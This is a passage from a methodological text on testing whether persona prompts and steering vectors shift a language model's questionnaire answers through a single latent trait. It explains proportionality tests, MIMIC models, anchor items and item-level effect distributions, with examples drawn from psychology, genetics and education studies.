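where αᵢ belongs to the item and β_z belongs to the condition. If one manipulation shifts item one twice as far as item two, so must all the others. The researcher estimates the αs and βs from the item means, again by minimising the weighted distance between predicted and observed means, and compares what remains with a χ² distribution. There are d(p−1) shifts to explain. The model has d values of α and p−1 values of β, but one of these is redundant, because doubling every α and halving every β changes nothing. This leaves (d−1)(p−2) degrees of freedom. With only two conditions the number is zero, because one profile is always a multiple of itself.

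This test can pass even when the items don't shift in proportion to their loadings. Suppose a researcher has a prompt that produces pattern B and adds a milder version with exactly half the effect as the third condition. Item one shifts by 0.41 under the mild version and 0.82 under the full one. Item five shifts by 0.60 and 1.20, and the other items double in the same way. If the αs equal the shifts in pattern B and the βs are 0.5 and 1, the model reproduces all ten shifts exactly. Apart from sampling error, the statistic is zero at any sample size, although item five shifts almost three times as much as its loading implies.

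When a manipulation is applied at several doses and its effect on each item grows in proportion to the dose, the item shifts at different doses are multiples of one profile. The test then passes whether or not one latent trait mediates the effects. This matters for language models because the dose is easy to vary, either by adding qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to the same adjectives or by adding the same steering vector at several strengths.

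The procedure can mislead because nothing in it ties the αs to the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's second theorem states that such αs and βs exist if and only if the shifts are proportional to the loadings. But when they prove that the αs and βs imply proportionality, they define the loadings as multiples of the αs. This shows only that some set of loadings would make the shifts proportional. Only the loading-based test checks whether those loadings also explain the covariances between items.

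The loading-free test is informative only if the manipulations differ in kind, so that their profiles would probably differ if full mediation were false. A researcher could compare a list of adjectives, a life story that implies an outgoing person without using any of those adjectives, and a steering vector. If the life story produces pattern A and the adjectives produce pattern B, item five shifts half as far as item one under the life story and about one and a half times as far under the adjectives, and no single set of αs can fit both. Two adjective lists that both contain "talkative" would be a poor choice, because they probably share a direct effect on the items about talking.

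Different manipulations can also share a side effect unrelated to their wording. If all three made the language model agree more with every statement, each could produce a version of pattern C, and the loading-free test would pass. It is therefore better to run both tests. If only the loading-based test fails, the cause could be correlated errors or a direct effect that all the manipulations share, but correlated errors can't explain a failure on the loading-free test.

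### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using death within four years in place of a manipulation. They could do this because a structural model restricts how items relate to later outcomes as well as to manipulations. For each item, they compared the earlier answers of people who later died with those of people who survived, then tested whether the differences were proportional to the items' loadings.

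The test didn't require adjusting for confounders such as poverty, which might both lower satisfaction and shorten lives. Under a structural model, poverty can be associated with the answers only through the trait, so the association it creates between the answers and mortality must also be proportional to the loadings.

Among 12,135 people with complete records, the loading-based test gave a statistic of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom (p of about 1 in 90 billion). The loading-free test required more than two groups, so the researchers divided people by survival and by whether they had exercised at least once a week some years earlier. With four groups and 10,362 people, the statistic was 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom. Survival and exercise are different kinds of variable, so this application avoids the problem with graded doses, and its result can't be an artefact of correlated errors.

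In *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020), VanderWeele describes an extreme case in which one item truly has a causal relation to an outcome and another has none. A structural model could explain this only by giving the second item a loading of zero, and then that item wouldn't be an indicator of the trait. The scale's fifth item, about living one's life over and changing almost nothing, comes close to this case.

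VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude from the rejection that no single quantity called life satisfaction both underlies these five answers and accounts for their relations with mortality. In their view, the data can't settle whether absence of regret belongs in a measure of life satisfaction, because that depends on what the concept should cover. Dropping the regret item might make the other four more alike in their relations with mortality, but they could still differ in how they relate to other outcomes or respond to treatments.

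The rejection also doesn't identify the true causal structure. There may be several traits or none, and outside causes may act on both the trait and single items. For a persona prompt, a failed test means that one trait didn't mediate the whole effect, but the trait may still have shifted. In pattern B, four of the five items look exactly as they would if the trait had risen.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend analysing items one by one until a scale has passed such tests with many treatments and outcomes. They would count repeated passes as evidence for a structural model but not as proof, because other mechanisms can also produce proportional shifts.

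### Comparing two estimates of the same loading

A different way to run the test comes from political science, where experimenters often measure one attitude with several questions. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, start from the fact that an experiment provides two separate estimates of each loading. They set the loading of item one to 1, so that the trait has the same units as that item. The loading of item j is then

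λⱼ = Cov(T, xⱼ) / Cov(T, x₁)

which is the shift of item j divided by the shift of item one, and also

λⱼ = Cov(xₖ, xⱼ) / Cov(xₖ, x₁)

where k is any third item. The version with the treatment assumes that the treatment affects the items only through the trait and that it moves the trait at all. The version with the third item assumes that its error is unrelated to the errors of the other two. If all the assumptions hold, the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

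Regressing item j on item one would be simpler, but it gives the wrong ratio of loadings because item one contains error. In the five-item example, items one and five have a covariance of 0.32. If item one has a variance of 1, the regression slope is 0.32, while the true ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Using the treatment or a third item as an instrumental variable removes this bias. With item two as the instrument, the estimate is 0.28/0.56 = 0.5, and items three and four give the same result.

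The item shifts give 0.50 in pattern A, 1.46 in pattern B and 1.00 in pattern C. Only pattern A agrees with the covariances.

This version also helps with diagnosis. If the estimates from different third items disagree, the errors are probably correlated or the items measure more than one trait. A direct effect is the more likely explanation if those estimates agree and only the estimate from the treatment differs.

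Fu and Green also turn the comparison into a test between two models of the whole experiment. In the agnostic model, which economists call seemingly unrelated regression, the treatment has a separate effect on each outcome, and the outcomes may correlate for any reason. In the latent variable model, the treatment affects the outcomes only through one trait. With one treatment and three outcomes, the agnostic model has 10 free parameters and reproduces the observed variances and covariances perfectly. The latent variable model has 8: the variance of the treatment, its effect on the trait, the remaining variance of the trait, two loadings and three error variances. Because it is a restricted version of the agnostic model, a likelihood-ratio test with 2 degrees of freedom can show whether it fits significantly worse. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's loading-based test also has 2 degrees of freedom,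 since (3−1)(2−1) = 2.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt had considered this kind of comparison but preferred their own tests. They were concerned that the fit of a full structural equation model can depend on features unrelated to mediation, and that fitting one usually requires stronger assumptions about distributions. However, the comparison is easier to run than their tests because standard structural equation software can do it. In Fu and Green's application, switching to a different estimator with bootstrapped standard errors barely changed the results.

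That application is a reanalysis of a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2020), who sent canvassers to people's doors to talk about immigration. In the full version of the conversation, canvasser and resident exchanged personal stories without judging each other. An abbreviated version left out this exchange, and a control group had neither conversation. Fu and Green analysed two outcomes among the 1,578 respondents, an index of five questions about attitudes to undocumented immigrants and another of three questions about policy. They set the loading of the attitude index to 1 and estimated the loading of the policy index at 1.653, or 1.549 when they controlled for pre-experiment attitudes.

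Under full mediation, anything that moves the trait should move the policy index about one and a half times as far as the attitude index. The separate regressions, with the control for earlier attitudes, gave these estimates:

| Cause | Effect on attitude index | Effect on policy index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.418 | 0.689 | 1.65 |
| Abbreviated conversation | 0.088 | 0.143 | 1.63 |
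| Attitudes before the experiment | 0.662 | 1.025 | 1.55 |

The ratios are close, and the likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.980, so Fu and Green had no reason to reject the latent variable model. They also tested whether the loadings and error variances were the same in all three groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.171).

This is weaker support for mediation than a p-value of 0.980 might suggest. The abbreviated conversation's effects are smaller than their standard errors, so its ratio is almost uninformative. The two conversations also have much in common, so they are close to two doses of one manipulation. The most useful comparison is between the full conversation and earlier attitudes, because these are different kinds of cause. Their ratios, 1.65 and 1.55, do appear to agree.

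The outcomes are also indexes, which don't show which answers changed. The attitude index would have risen even if the conversation had changed the answer to only one of its five questions. Fu and Green recommend indexes because their model requires outcomes that rise linearly with the trait, and a sum of many coarse answers comes closer to this than any single answer does. To find out whether a manipulation acted on single items, a researcher has to keep the items separate, even though each is coarser than the index. Recording a language model's expected answer instead of its most probable option partly makes up for this coarseness.

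### Twins and the Big Five

Researchers can also test proportionality with causes they don't control, such as genes and life experiences. If extraversion is a single trait that produces the answers to extraversion items, these causes can influence the answers only by changing extraversion. Genes and life experiences should then affect the items in the same ratios because, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains, every influence has to pass through the trait, which has one pattern of loadings.

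Twins make it possible to estimate the two patterns separately. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Suppose that one twin's answer to item i predicts the other twin's answer to item j better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones. Geneticists attribute the difference to genes. From many such comparisons they estimate how strongly each item depends on genetic influences (a₁, a₂ and so on) and on influences from each person's own environment (e₁, e₂ and so on). Full mediation requires

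a₁/a₂ = e₁/e₂

for every pair of items on a scale. A *common pathway* model imposes this restriction by sending all influences through the trait. An *independent pathway* model drops it and lets genes and environment act on each item directly. The logic is that of the loading-free test, with two causes that plainly differ in kind.

Franić (2014) made this comparison for the Big Five, using data from 2,805 pairs of adult Dutch twins on a 60-item personality questionnaire with 12 items per trait. The independent pathway model fitted much better, with a χ² difference of 3,115 on 55 degrees of freedom (proportionality fixes 11 ratios in each of the five scales). Franić repeated the test with 94 extra loadings in the model, to address the possible objection that five separate factors don't fit the questionnaire very well because many items also depend on a second trait. The difference was then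 4,034 on 149 degrees of freedom, and full mediation failed again.

The Big Five traits could still have a causal role despite this result. With thousands of respondents, even modest departures from proportionality produce very large test statistics, and the RMSEA, a common measure of misfit per degree of freedom, was nearly the same for both models (0.029, and 0.025 with the extra loadings; Franić treats anything below 0.08 as acceptable). When Franić analysed the genetic and environmental covariances separately, each gave five factors that closely resembled the usual Big Five, which a purely item-by-item mechanism wouldn't have to produce. Full mediation might therefore be a good approximation that fails for a limited number of items, or violations of other assumptions, such as linearity, might partly explain the result. Franić still gives most weight to the formal comparison of the models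 because it isolates the proportionality restriction, whereas overall fit also depends on the rest of the model.

Other scales have failed the same test. In 17,511 Dutch twins averaging seven years old, Franić found that genetic and environmental influences on symptoms of anxiety, withdrawal and bodily complaints didn't pass entirely through the corresponding traits. *Using Bifactor Twin Modeling to Assess the Genetic and Environmental Dimensionality* also reports that a model with independent pathways better fit the symptoms of adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

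People's answers to well-established questionnaires can therefore fail this test too. To claim that a persona prompt works less through a trait than ordinary causes do in people, a researcher would have to compare how far the item shifts depart from proportionality in each case.

### Single genetic variants

Twin studies treat all of a person's genes as one cause. With DNA data, researchers can instead treat each genetic variant as a separate, very weak manipulation and measure how much it shifts each item. Most of the variants in these studies are SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), places in the genome where people differ by one letter.

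In *Item-level analyses reveal genetic heterogeneity in neuroticism*, Nagel, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) analyzed the answers of about 380,000 people to 12 yes-or-no questions about neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry and sadness. They searched the genome for variants associated with each item and with the total score. Of the 255 regions they found, 138 were significant for at least one item but not for the total.

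If a variant acted through one trait, its effect would usually be easiest to detect in the total score, because adding items averages out their errors. The large number of regions that appear only at the item level therefore suggests effects on particular items. These counts alone don't refute mediation, because a variant with perfectly proportional effects can narrowly reach the significance threshold for one item and narrowly miss it for the total.

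The gene CADM2 is a clearer case because it was significantly associated with all four items in a cluster about worry and nervousness, but with none of the four in a cluster about loneliness and low mood. It was also associated with the total score, so someone studying only the totals would have called it a gene for neuroticism.

*Genomic structural equation modelling provides insights into the multivariate genetic architecture* (Grotzinger, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) introduced Q_SNP, a statistic that tests proportionality for each genetic variant. The paper's method, Genomic SEM, first estimates how strongly each item loads on a common genetic factor. It then compares two models of a single variant. In one, the variant affects the items only through the factor, so its effects must be proportional to the loadings. In the other, it has a separate effect on each item. Q_SNP measures how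 much worse the first model fits and follows a χ² distribution when that model is true. It is essentially a loading-based test repeated for every variant in the genome.

With the same 12 neuroticism items, Grotzinger and colleagues found 118 independent places in the genome associated with the common factor. They also found 69 with a significant Q_SNP, where the effects on the items were not proportional to the items' loadings.

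Because these studies test so many variants, they call a result significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genomic dimensions deconstruct the clinical heterogeneity of bipolar disorder* applies this threshold to Q_SNP and interprets variants with p-values above it as acting through the common factor. But a variant with a Q_SNP p-value of 0.00001 would count as mediated under this rule, even though its effects fit the loadings very poorly. A stricter threshold gives more protection against false claims of direct effects, but it makes a pass weaker evidence for mediation. A researcher who tested hundreds of persona prompts and corrected the threshold for the number of tests would have the same problem.

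Grotzinger and colleagues then split neuroticism into more than one factor. With two factors, 28 of the 69 places still had a significant Q_SNP, and with three factors, 20 did. Most of the apparent direct effects were therefore compatible with mediation by narrower traits.

The theorem extends to this situation. If the items depend on two traits, each item shift is

Δᵢ = λᵢ₁δ₁ + λᵢ₂δ₂

where λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the item's loadings on the two traits and δ₁ and δ₂ are the shifts in those traits. As VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note, data can still contradict such a model as long as there are more items than traits. Five items with known loadings on two traits leave three degrees of freedom for one manipulation, while five traits would fit any five shifts if their loadings were sufficiently different. A persona prompt that raises assertiveness more than sociability could fail a test for a single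 extraversion trait and pass one for these two. The researcher should choose the narrower traits from the control condition, before looking at the shifts, since otherwise it would be easy to invent a second trait that explains whatever the first one didn't.

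## Fitting a MIMIC model and measuring item-specific effects

Researchers can fit a MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model to find out which items a manipulation affected directly and how strongly. The items are the indicators of the latent trait, and the manipulation is one of its causes.

Karl Jöreskog and Arthur Goldberger described the MIMIC model in 1975. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, trace it to slightly earlier work by Zellner and Goldberger, and credit Bengt Muthén with extending it in the 1980s to categorical answers such as right or wrong. Test developers could then use it to look for biased items, on which two groups of equally able people have different chances of answering correctly. The general name for this is differential item functioning (DIF). If a persona prompt has a direct effect on an item,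 that item shows DIF between the two conditions.

### The two equations

The model has one equation for the trait and one for each item:

η = δT + u

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + κᵢT + εᵢ

As before, T is the manipulation and δ is the trait shift. The term u covers all other differences between respondents on the trait. The item equation adds a direct effect, κᵢ (kappa), to the one-factor equation. This effect is how much the manipulation changes the expected answer of a respondent whose trait level stays the same.

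Taking averages in each condition and subtracting gives the item shift:

Δᵢ = λᵢδ + κᵢ

The product λᵢδ is the part of item i's shift that is mediated by the trait. If every κᵢ is zero, each item's shift equals λᵢδ, so the shifts are proportional to the loadings.

### The sequence of fits

The analyst first fits the full-mediation model, which has no direct effects. If it fits badly, the analyst refits it once for each item, adding a direct effect on that item alone, and records the drop in the χ² statistic. Each drop has 1 degree of freedom because each refit adds one parameter. The analyst keeps the direct effect with the largest significant drop and repeats the procedure with the remaining items until no further addition significantly improves the fit.

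Testing many items produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a 300-item inventory would yield about 15 significant direct effects even if none existed. With five items, the simplest correction is to test each at the 1% level, which requires a drop in chi-square of at least 6.63. For long inventories, Chen and colleagues suggest the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the items flagged.

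The table below applies the first round to pattern B, where item five shifts by 1.20 and the other four shift roughly in proportion to their loadings. As in the earlier calculation, it assumes the loadings are known and each item has a variance of 1 within conditions.

| Item with a direct effect | Estimated direct effect | Drop in χ², 100 respondents per condition | Drop in χ², 1,000 respondents per condition |
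|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 35.9 | 359.3 |

With 100 respondents per condition, only item five exceeds the threshold of 6.63. With 1,000, items one and two also exceed it, even though the manipulation has no direct effect on them, because item five's unmodeled direct effect inflates the estimated trait shift. Once the model includes that effect, the χ² for the whole model falls to 0.9, so no other item can come close to the threshold. It is therefore safer to add direct effects one at a time than to add every significant one at once.

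Some researchers add them all at once and then check again. *Biases in the measurement of health-related quality of life in the EQ-5D-5L* compared people with amputations or other serious injuries with uninjured people on a five-item health questionnaire. It tested each item against the rest, freed all those with significant direct effects, and repeated this until the same items were flagged in two consecutive rounds. This would also give the right answer in pattern B, because items one and two would no longer look unusual in the second round.

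Whichever procedure the analyst uses, it selects the direct effects and calculates their p-values from the same data. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that such p-values and confidence intervals generally don't have their stated error rates, and that refitting the chosen model doesn't correct this. A researcher with human participants can select the direct effects in one half of the sample and estimate them in the other. With a language model, the researcher can easily write new background descriptions for the second step. If the researcher splits an existing set instead, all the wordings and both conditions of a description should go into the same half, because otherwise the halves aren't independent.

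### Why the direct effects cannot all be free

It may seem better to skip the search and estimate all five direct effects together. However, there are only five item shifts, and the model would have six unknowns to explain them, the trait shift and the five direct effects. For any number c, adding c to the trait shift and subtracting λᵢc from each direct effect leaves every item shift unchanged:

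λᵢ(δ + c) + (κᵢ − λᵢc) = λᵢδ + κᵢ

The analyst therefore has to assume that at least one item has no direct effect. This anchor item fixes the size of the trait shift, and the direct effects on the other items follow from it. For pattern B, two choices of anchor give very different results:

| Estimate | Items 1–4 as anchors | Item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Trait shift | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Direct effect on item 1 | 0 | −1.58 |
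| Direct effect on item 2 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Direct effect on item 3 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Direct effect on item 4 | 0 | −1.02 |
| Direct effect on item 5 | 0.80 | 0 |

If items one to four are the anchors, the model estimates that a persona prompt raised extraversion by one standard deviation and added a further 0.80 to item five. If item five is the anchor instead, the estimated rise in extraversion is three standard deviations, and the language model's answers to every other item are lower than that rise predicts. The second version reproduces the item shifts exactly, while the first misses them by at most 0.02, which is within sampling error even with 1,000 respondents per condition. Using item one as the only anchor would fit exactly as well as using item five, but the estimated trait shift would be 1.03 standard deviations.

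Most people would find the account with one direct effect more believable, but that judgement isn't based on the data, and collecting more answers wouldn't make either account fit better than the other. Wallin and Huang give a similar example with five yes-or-no items, three with no direct effect and two with effects of 0.6 and 0.8. If the item with the 0.8 effect is the anchor, it appears to have no direct effect, and the three items that actually have none each appear to have an effect of −0.8.

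Full mediation fails for pattern B whichever item is the anchor, and the difference between two items' ratios of shift to loading stays the same. Item five's ratio exceeds item one's by 1.98, so at least one of the two must have a direct effect, but we can't tell which from the data.

### Choosing anchors

The most defensible anchors are items that the researcher has a reason, before seeing any results, to consider unaffected. If a persona prompt contains the word "talkative", items about talking and conversation are poor anchors, and an item about enjoying crowded places is a better one. Such choices can still be wrong, because a prompt can influence an item without sharing any words with it. Item content gives even less guidance for a steering vector, which has no wording to compare with the items.

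Without such knowledge, many analysts test each item using all the others as anchors, as in the table of χ² drops. This works when direct effects are rare. When several items have direct effects in the same direction, those effects bias the estimated trait shift. Some of them can then go undetected, which Chen and colleagues call masking, and items without direct effects can appear to have them, which they call swamping.

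Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no chosen anchors. Among all the combinations of trait shift and direct effects that fit equally well, it selects the one with the smallest total direct effect, ignoring signs. In a linear model with known loadings, the analyst looks for the δ that minimises

Σ |Δᵢ − λᵢδ|

The solution is the median of the shift-to-loading ratios, weighted by the loadings. For pattern B, the median is 1.02 and the direct effects add up to 0.85, almost all of it on item five. Anchoring on item five instead would give direct effects that add up to 5.20. A median is a sensible choice because one extreme item barely influences it.

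The method recovers the true trait shift if the manipulation has no direct effect on enough of the items. The number needed depends on how much the loadings differ. When the largest loading is twice the smallest, as in the example, recovery is guaranteed if more than two thirds of the items, here at least four of five, are free of direct effects. Fewer can suffice if positive and negative direct effects balance. Chen and colleagues also derive confidence intervals and p-values that remain valid without known anchors, provided enough items are free of direct effects.

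Other methods estimate all the parameters together and add a penalty that pushes small direct effects to exactly zero. A 2025 training course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, *Differential Item Functioning Slides*, does this with the R package regDIF, which can handle several causes at once. The analyst has to choose how strong the penalty is, and there is no agreed way to do so. Chen and colleagues found that their method and the penalised one classified items about equally well when direct effects were large, but the penalised method doesn't supply valid p-values. A Bayesian analyst can instead assume that all the direct effects are small but not exactly zero. The result then depends partly on how small the analyst expects them to be.

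All these methods assume that direct effects are rare, so they can mislead in pattern C, where every item has one. Suppose a persona prompt doesn't change the trait but makes the language model agree more, adding 0.60 to every item. The true direct effects then total 3.00, but assuming a trait shift anywhere between 0.86 and 1.00 reduces the total to 0.60. Chen and colleagues' criterion would therefore attribute most of the change to the trait. It doesn't identify a single value for the shift, because the total is the same throughout that range.

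Persona prompts may well have many small direct effects, since one adjective can match several items. A researcher should therefore report the trait shift under a few plausible sets of anchors. If the shift stays near 1.0 under every set, the choice of anchors hardly matters, but if it ranges from 0.2 to 1.5, the data don't support a claim about its size.

### Direct effects that depend on the trait level

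So far, each direct effect has been the same for all respondents. But the word "talkative" in a prompt might greatly change how a shy character answers an item about talking and hardly change how an outgoing one does. The analyst can allow for this by adding the product of the trait and the manipulation to the item equation:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + κᵢT + ωᵢηT + εᵢ

The direct effect is now κᵢ + ωᵢη, so it changes by ωᵢ (omega) for each unit of the trait. Psychometricians call DIF uniform when ωᵢ is zero and nonuniform otherwise.

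Montoya and Jeon show in *MIMIC Models for Uniform and Nonuniform DIF as Moderated Mediation Models* that this structure is the same as moderated mediation, a standard model for causes that work partly through another variable. The effect through the trait is the indirect effect, κᵢ is the direct effect, and the trait also moderates the direct effect. Once ωᵢ is in the model, κᵢ is therefore the direct effect only for respondents whose trait level is zero.

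If κ₅ is 0.80 and ω₅ is −0.30, the direct effect on item five is 1.10 for a respondent one standard deviation below zero and 0.20 for a respondent two standard deviations above it. Reporting only 0.80 would hide this difference, so Montoya and Jeon recommend calculating the direct effect at several trait levels. The sign of ωᵢ can also differ between items. *The multiple indicator multiple cause model for cognitive neuroscience* found nine items whose relation to the trait changed with the causes in the model, becoming stronger for some items and weaker for others.

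In this example, the interaction lowers the loading from 0.40 to 0.10 in the manipulated condition. A change in the spread of the trait can look similar. If a strong persona makes all the background characters almost equally extraverted, the items covary less in that condition, and in a model that assumes equal spread this may appear as a change in every loading. Lee, Han and Choi discuss the resulting false alarms in *A Bayesian Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis Approach for DIF Detection* and recommend a more flexible model, in which the manipulation can also change the variance of the trait. Chen and colleagues include a separate variance for each group in their MIMIC model, and separate variances should be the default for strong personas.

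### Models for ordered answers

The equations above treat answers as numbers on a continuous scale, which is reasonable when the researcher records expected values and few of them lie near the ends of the scale. When answers are restricted to five options, or to yes and no, it is better to model the probability of each answer. Such models usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of giving an answer to the probability of not giving it.

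In the mediation test, a linear analysis can suggest a direct effect where there is none. Suppose a persona acts only through the trait and raises the log-odds of agreeing by 1 on two items with equal loadings. If 50% of respondents already agree with one item and 90% with the other, agreement rises to 73% and 96%. The shifts are 23 and 6 percentage points, although the trait affected both items equally on the log-odds scale.

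For an item with ordered options, Wallin and Huang describe a model of the log-odds of choosing option r or a higher one. In the notation used here,

log-odds(xᵢ ≥ r) = λᵢη − tᵢᵣ + κᵢᵣT

where the threshold tᵢᵣ sets how hard it is to reach option r. A five-point item has four thresholds. The direct effect can be the same at all of them or differ, so that a prompt containing the word "extremely" might turn many 4s into 5s without turning 2s into 3s. A single number for the direct effect on that item would then be misleading.

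These models also make stronger assumptions than the linear one. Fu and Green simulated an experiment in which the trait rose by 2 units on average and used an item response model that assumed the same rise for everyone. When they let the rise vary between respondents, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates became substantially biased. Some background characters will probably respond to a persona more than others, so both kinds of analysis are worth running to see whether they agree.

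### How large the departures are

With enough simulated respondents, even a trivial direct effect becomes statistically significant. In the five-item example, a direct effect of 0.05 on item five would typically reach the corrected threshold with about 4,700 respondents per condition.

Test developers usually classify DIF as negligible, moderate or large. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) explains that several of the cut-offs come from simulations that aligned one measure of effect size with another. Applying these cut-offs to language models would be risky because simulated answers can vary so little. If a direct effect equals a tenth of a standard deviation among people, the same number of scale points would typically be over a third of a standard deviation among GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents.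 Reporting direct effects in scale points, alongside the part of the shift mediated by the trait, avoids this ambiguity.

### Treating item effects as a distribution

With 300 items, a list of 300 direct effects is hard to interpret. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, use a model that summarises them with one number. For yes-or-no items it is

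log-odds(xᵢ = 1) = η + bᵢ + κᵢT

where bᵢ is the easiness of item i, meaning how readily respondents agree with it. The trait equation is the same as in the MIMIC model. The difference is that the κᵢ come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The model doesn't need an anchor item because it assumes that the direct effects average zero, so δ is simply the effect on the average item. If σ is zero, the manipulation affects every item equally.

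Gilbert and colleagues applied the model to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million answers in total. Effects differed far more between items in some datasets than in others. In a trial of masks in Bangladesh, the effects on different COVID-19 symptoms were almost the same, as one would expect from a real common cause, since masks prevent infections and infections produce all the symptoms. A reading programme in the United States had very different effects on different vocabulary words, improving performance on one word by more than three standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the lessons may have covered some of the tested words more closely than others.

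Antidepressants fall between these cases. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) extended the model to ordered answers and applied it to 5,313 patients from 24 placebo-controlled trials who had completed a 17-item depression scale after six weeks. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the item effects was nearly as large as the average effect. About half of the variance in item effects came from larger effects on six core symptoms, including low mood and guilt. Many of the apparent direct effects may therefore reflect a narrower trait, as with the genetic effects on neuroticism.

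An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individual items. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with the Explanatory Item Response Model*, found that a literacy programme for about 8,000 third-grade pupils affected some items although its average effect was null. A persona prompt that leaves the total score unchanged may likewise alter individual answers.

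#### Precision and untested items

If items respond differently, the estimated average effect depends on which items happen to be on the questionnaire. Gilbert and colleagues include this in the standard error of the average effect:

SE = √(V + σ²/I)

where V is the sampling variance from respondents and I is the number of items. More respondents reduce V but don't affect σ²/I. With ten items and a σ of 0.40, the standard error can't fall below 0.13 even with a million respondents. In the most extreme of the 75 datasets, including the item variation made the standard error more than four times as large, which is like losing 15 of every 16 respondents.

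The researcher can also predict how the manipulation would affect an item that wasn't on the questionnaire. The 95% prediction interval for such an item is

δ ± 1.96 √(V + σ²/I + σ²)

With 20 items, an average effect of 0.60, a σ of 0.30 and a respondent standard error of 0.05, the confidence interval for the average is 0.44 to 0.76, so the manipulation clearly works on average. The prediction interval for a new item is −0.01 to 1.21, so another item from the same pool might not respond at all. For a financial literacy course in Brazil, the prediction interval was narrow, so other financial questions would probably have shown similar gains. For the antidepressants, the interval included harmful effects on untested symptoms.

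This interval is useful for language models because a claim that a persona "made the model extraverted" implies that the model would also respond differently to untested extraversion items. The calculation assumes that the untested items resemble the tested ones, and it can't predict the model's behaviour on a task outside the questionnaire.

#### The assumption of equal loadings

The standard version of Gilbert and colleagues' model gives every item the same loading, so σ is the wrong measure for a mediation test. A pure trait shift produces larger shifts on items with higher loadings, and this model would treat those differences as item-specific effects. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.16 in pattern A, where one trait explains everything, and zero in pattern C, which fails the proportionality test. Using σ would therefore make pattern C look more consistent with full mediation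 than pattern A.

Gilbert and colleagues discuss this problem and refit their datasets with a version of the model that lets the loadings differ. The new estimates of σ correlated at 0.92 with the original ones and were usually larger, so unequal loadings don't explain the variation found with the original model. For a persona prompt, a researcher should let the loadings differ from the start, even though that version takes more computing time and is harder to interpret. Earlier simulations suggest that even the simpler model needs about 500 respondents and 20 items.

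### When easy items imitate differences between respondents

Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024) show in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that direct effects on easy items can make a manipulation seem to work better on some respondents than on others, even when it affects everyone equally. For example, these direct effects could cause a persona prompt to raise the total score of introverted background characters more than that of extraverted ones.

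A scale might have two yes-or-no items, an easy one with bᵢ = 2 and a hard one with bᵢ = −2. Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of agreeing with the easy item and has no other effect. The probability of agreeing with that item rises from 50% to 73% for an introverted character with a trait level of −2, and from 98% to 99% for an extraverted character at +2. The expected total score rises by 0.23 for the introvert and 0.01 for the extravert, although the direct effect on the log-odds is the same. If the prompt acted on the hard item instead, the extravert would seem to respond more.

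Researchers can separate these explanations using the answers to individual items, but not using total scores alone. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues fit a model that allows respondents to react differently and item effects to correlate with easiness. They applied it to a reading programme with 2,174 pupils and a 20-item test. In an ordinary analysis, stronger readers benefited more, with a statistically significant interaction of 0.08. When the model allowed for item effects, the interaction fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The programme had helped most with the hardest items, and the correlation between easiness and effect was −0.74.

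The drop from 0.08 to 0.06 is small compared with the standard error of 0.04, so this trial doesn't prove that the interaction was spurious. The 75 datasets together provide stronger evidence, because the correlation between easiness and effect ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1 across them, and estimates of the interaction changed in the direction theory predicts.

The problem arises because the relation between the trait and the probability of an answer is curved, and it disappears when answers are truly continuous. Recording a language model's expected values should therefore reduce the problem, except near the ends of the scale, where expected values also can't change much.

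### Reporting the share that runs through the trait

Readers will usually want one number for how much of a persona's effect came through the trait. A natural choice is the trait's contribution to all the item shifts, divided by the change in the total score:

net share = δΣλᵢ / ΣΔᵢ

In this formula, positive and negative direct effects can cancel. A second version prevents this by adding up their sizes without signs:

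absolute share = Σ|λᵢδ| / (Σ|λᵢδ| + Σ|κᵢ|)

The table gives both shares for the three patterns, using Chen and colleagues' criterion to set the trait shift.

| Quantity | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait shift | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Sum of direct effects, ignoring signs | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Net share | 101% | 80% | 86% to 100% |
| Absolute share | 98% | 78% | 81% to 83% |

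The net share can miss direct effects that cancel out. In Pattern C, the trait shift is 1.00 and the direct effects are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They sum to zero, so the net share is 100% even though four of the five items depart from full mediation. The absolute share is lower, but sampling error makes every estimated direct effect differ from zero, so the estimated absolute share falls below 100% even when full mediation is true. The researcher can estimate this bias by simulating data with no direct effects and the same sample size.

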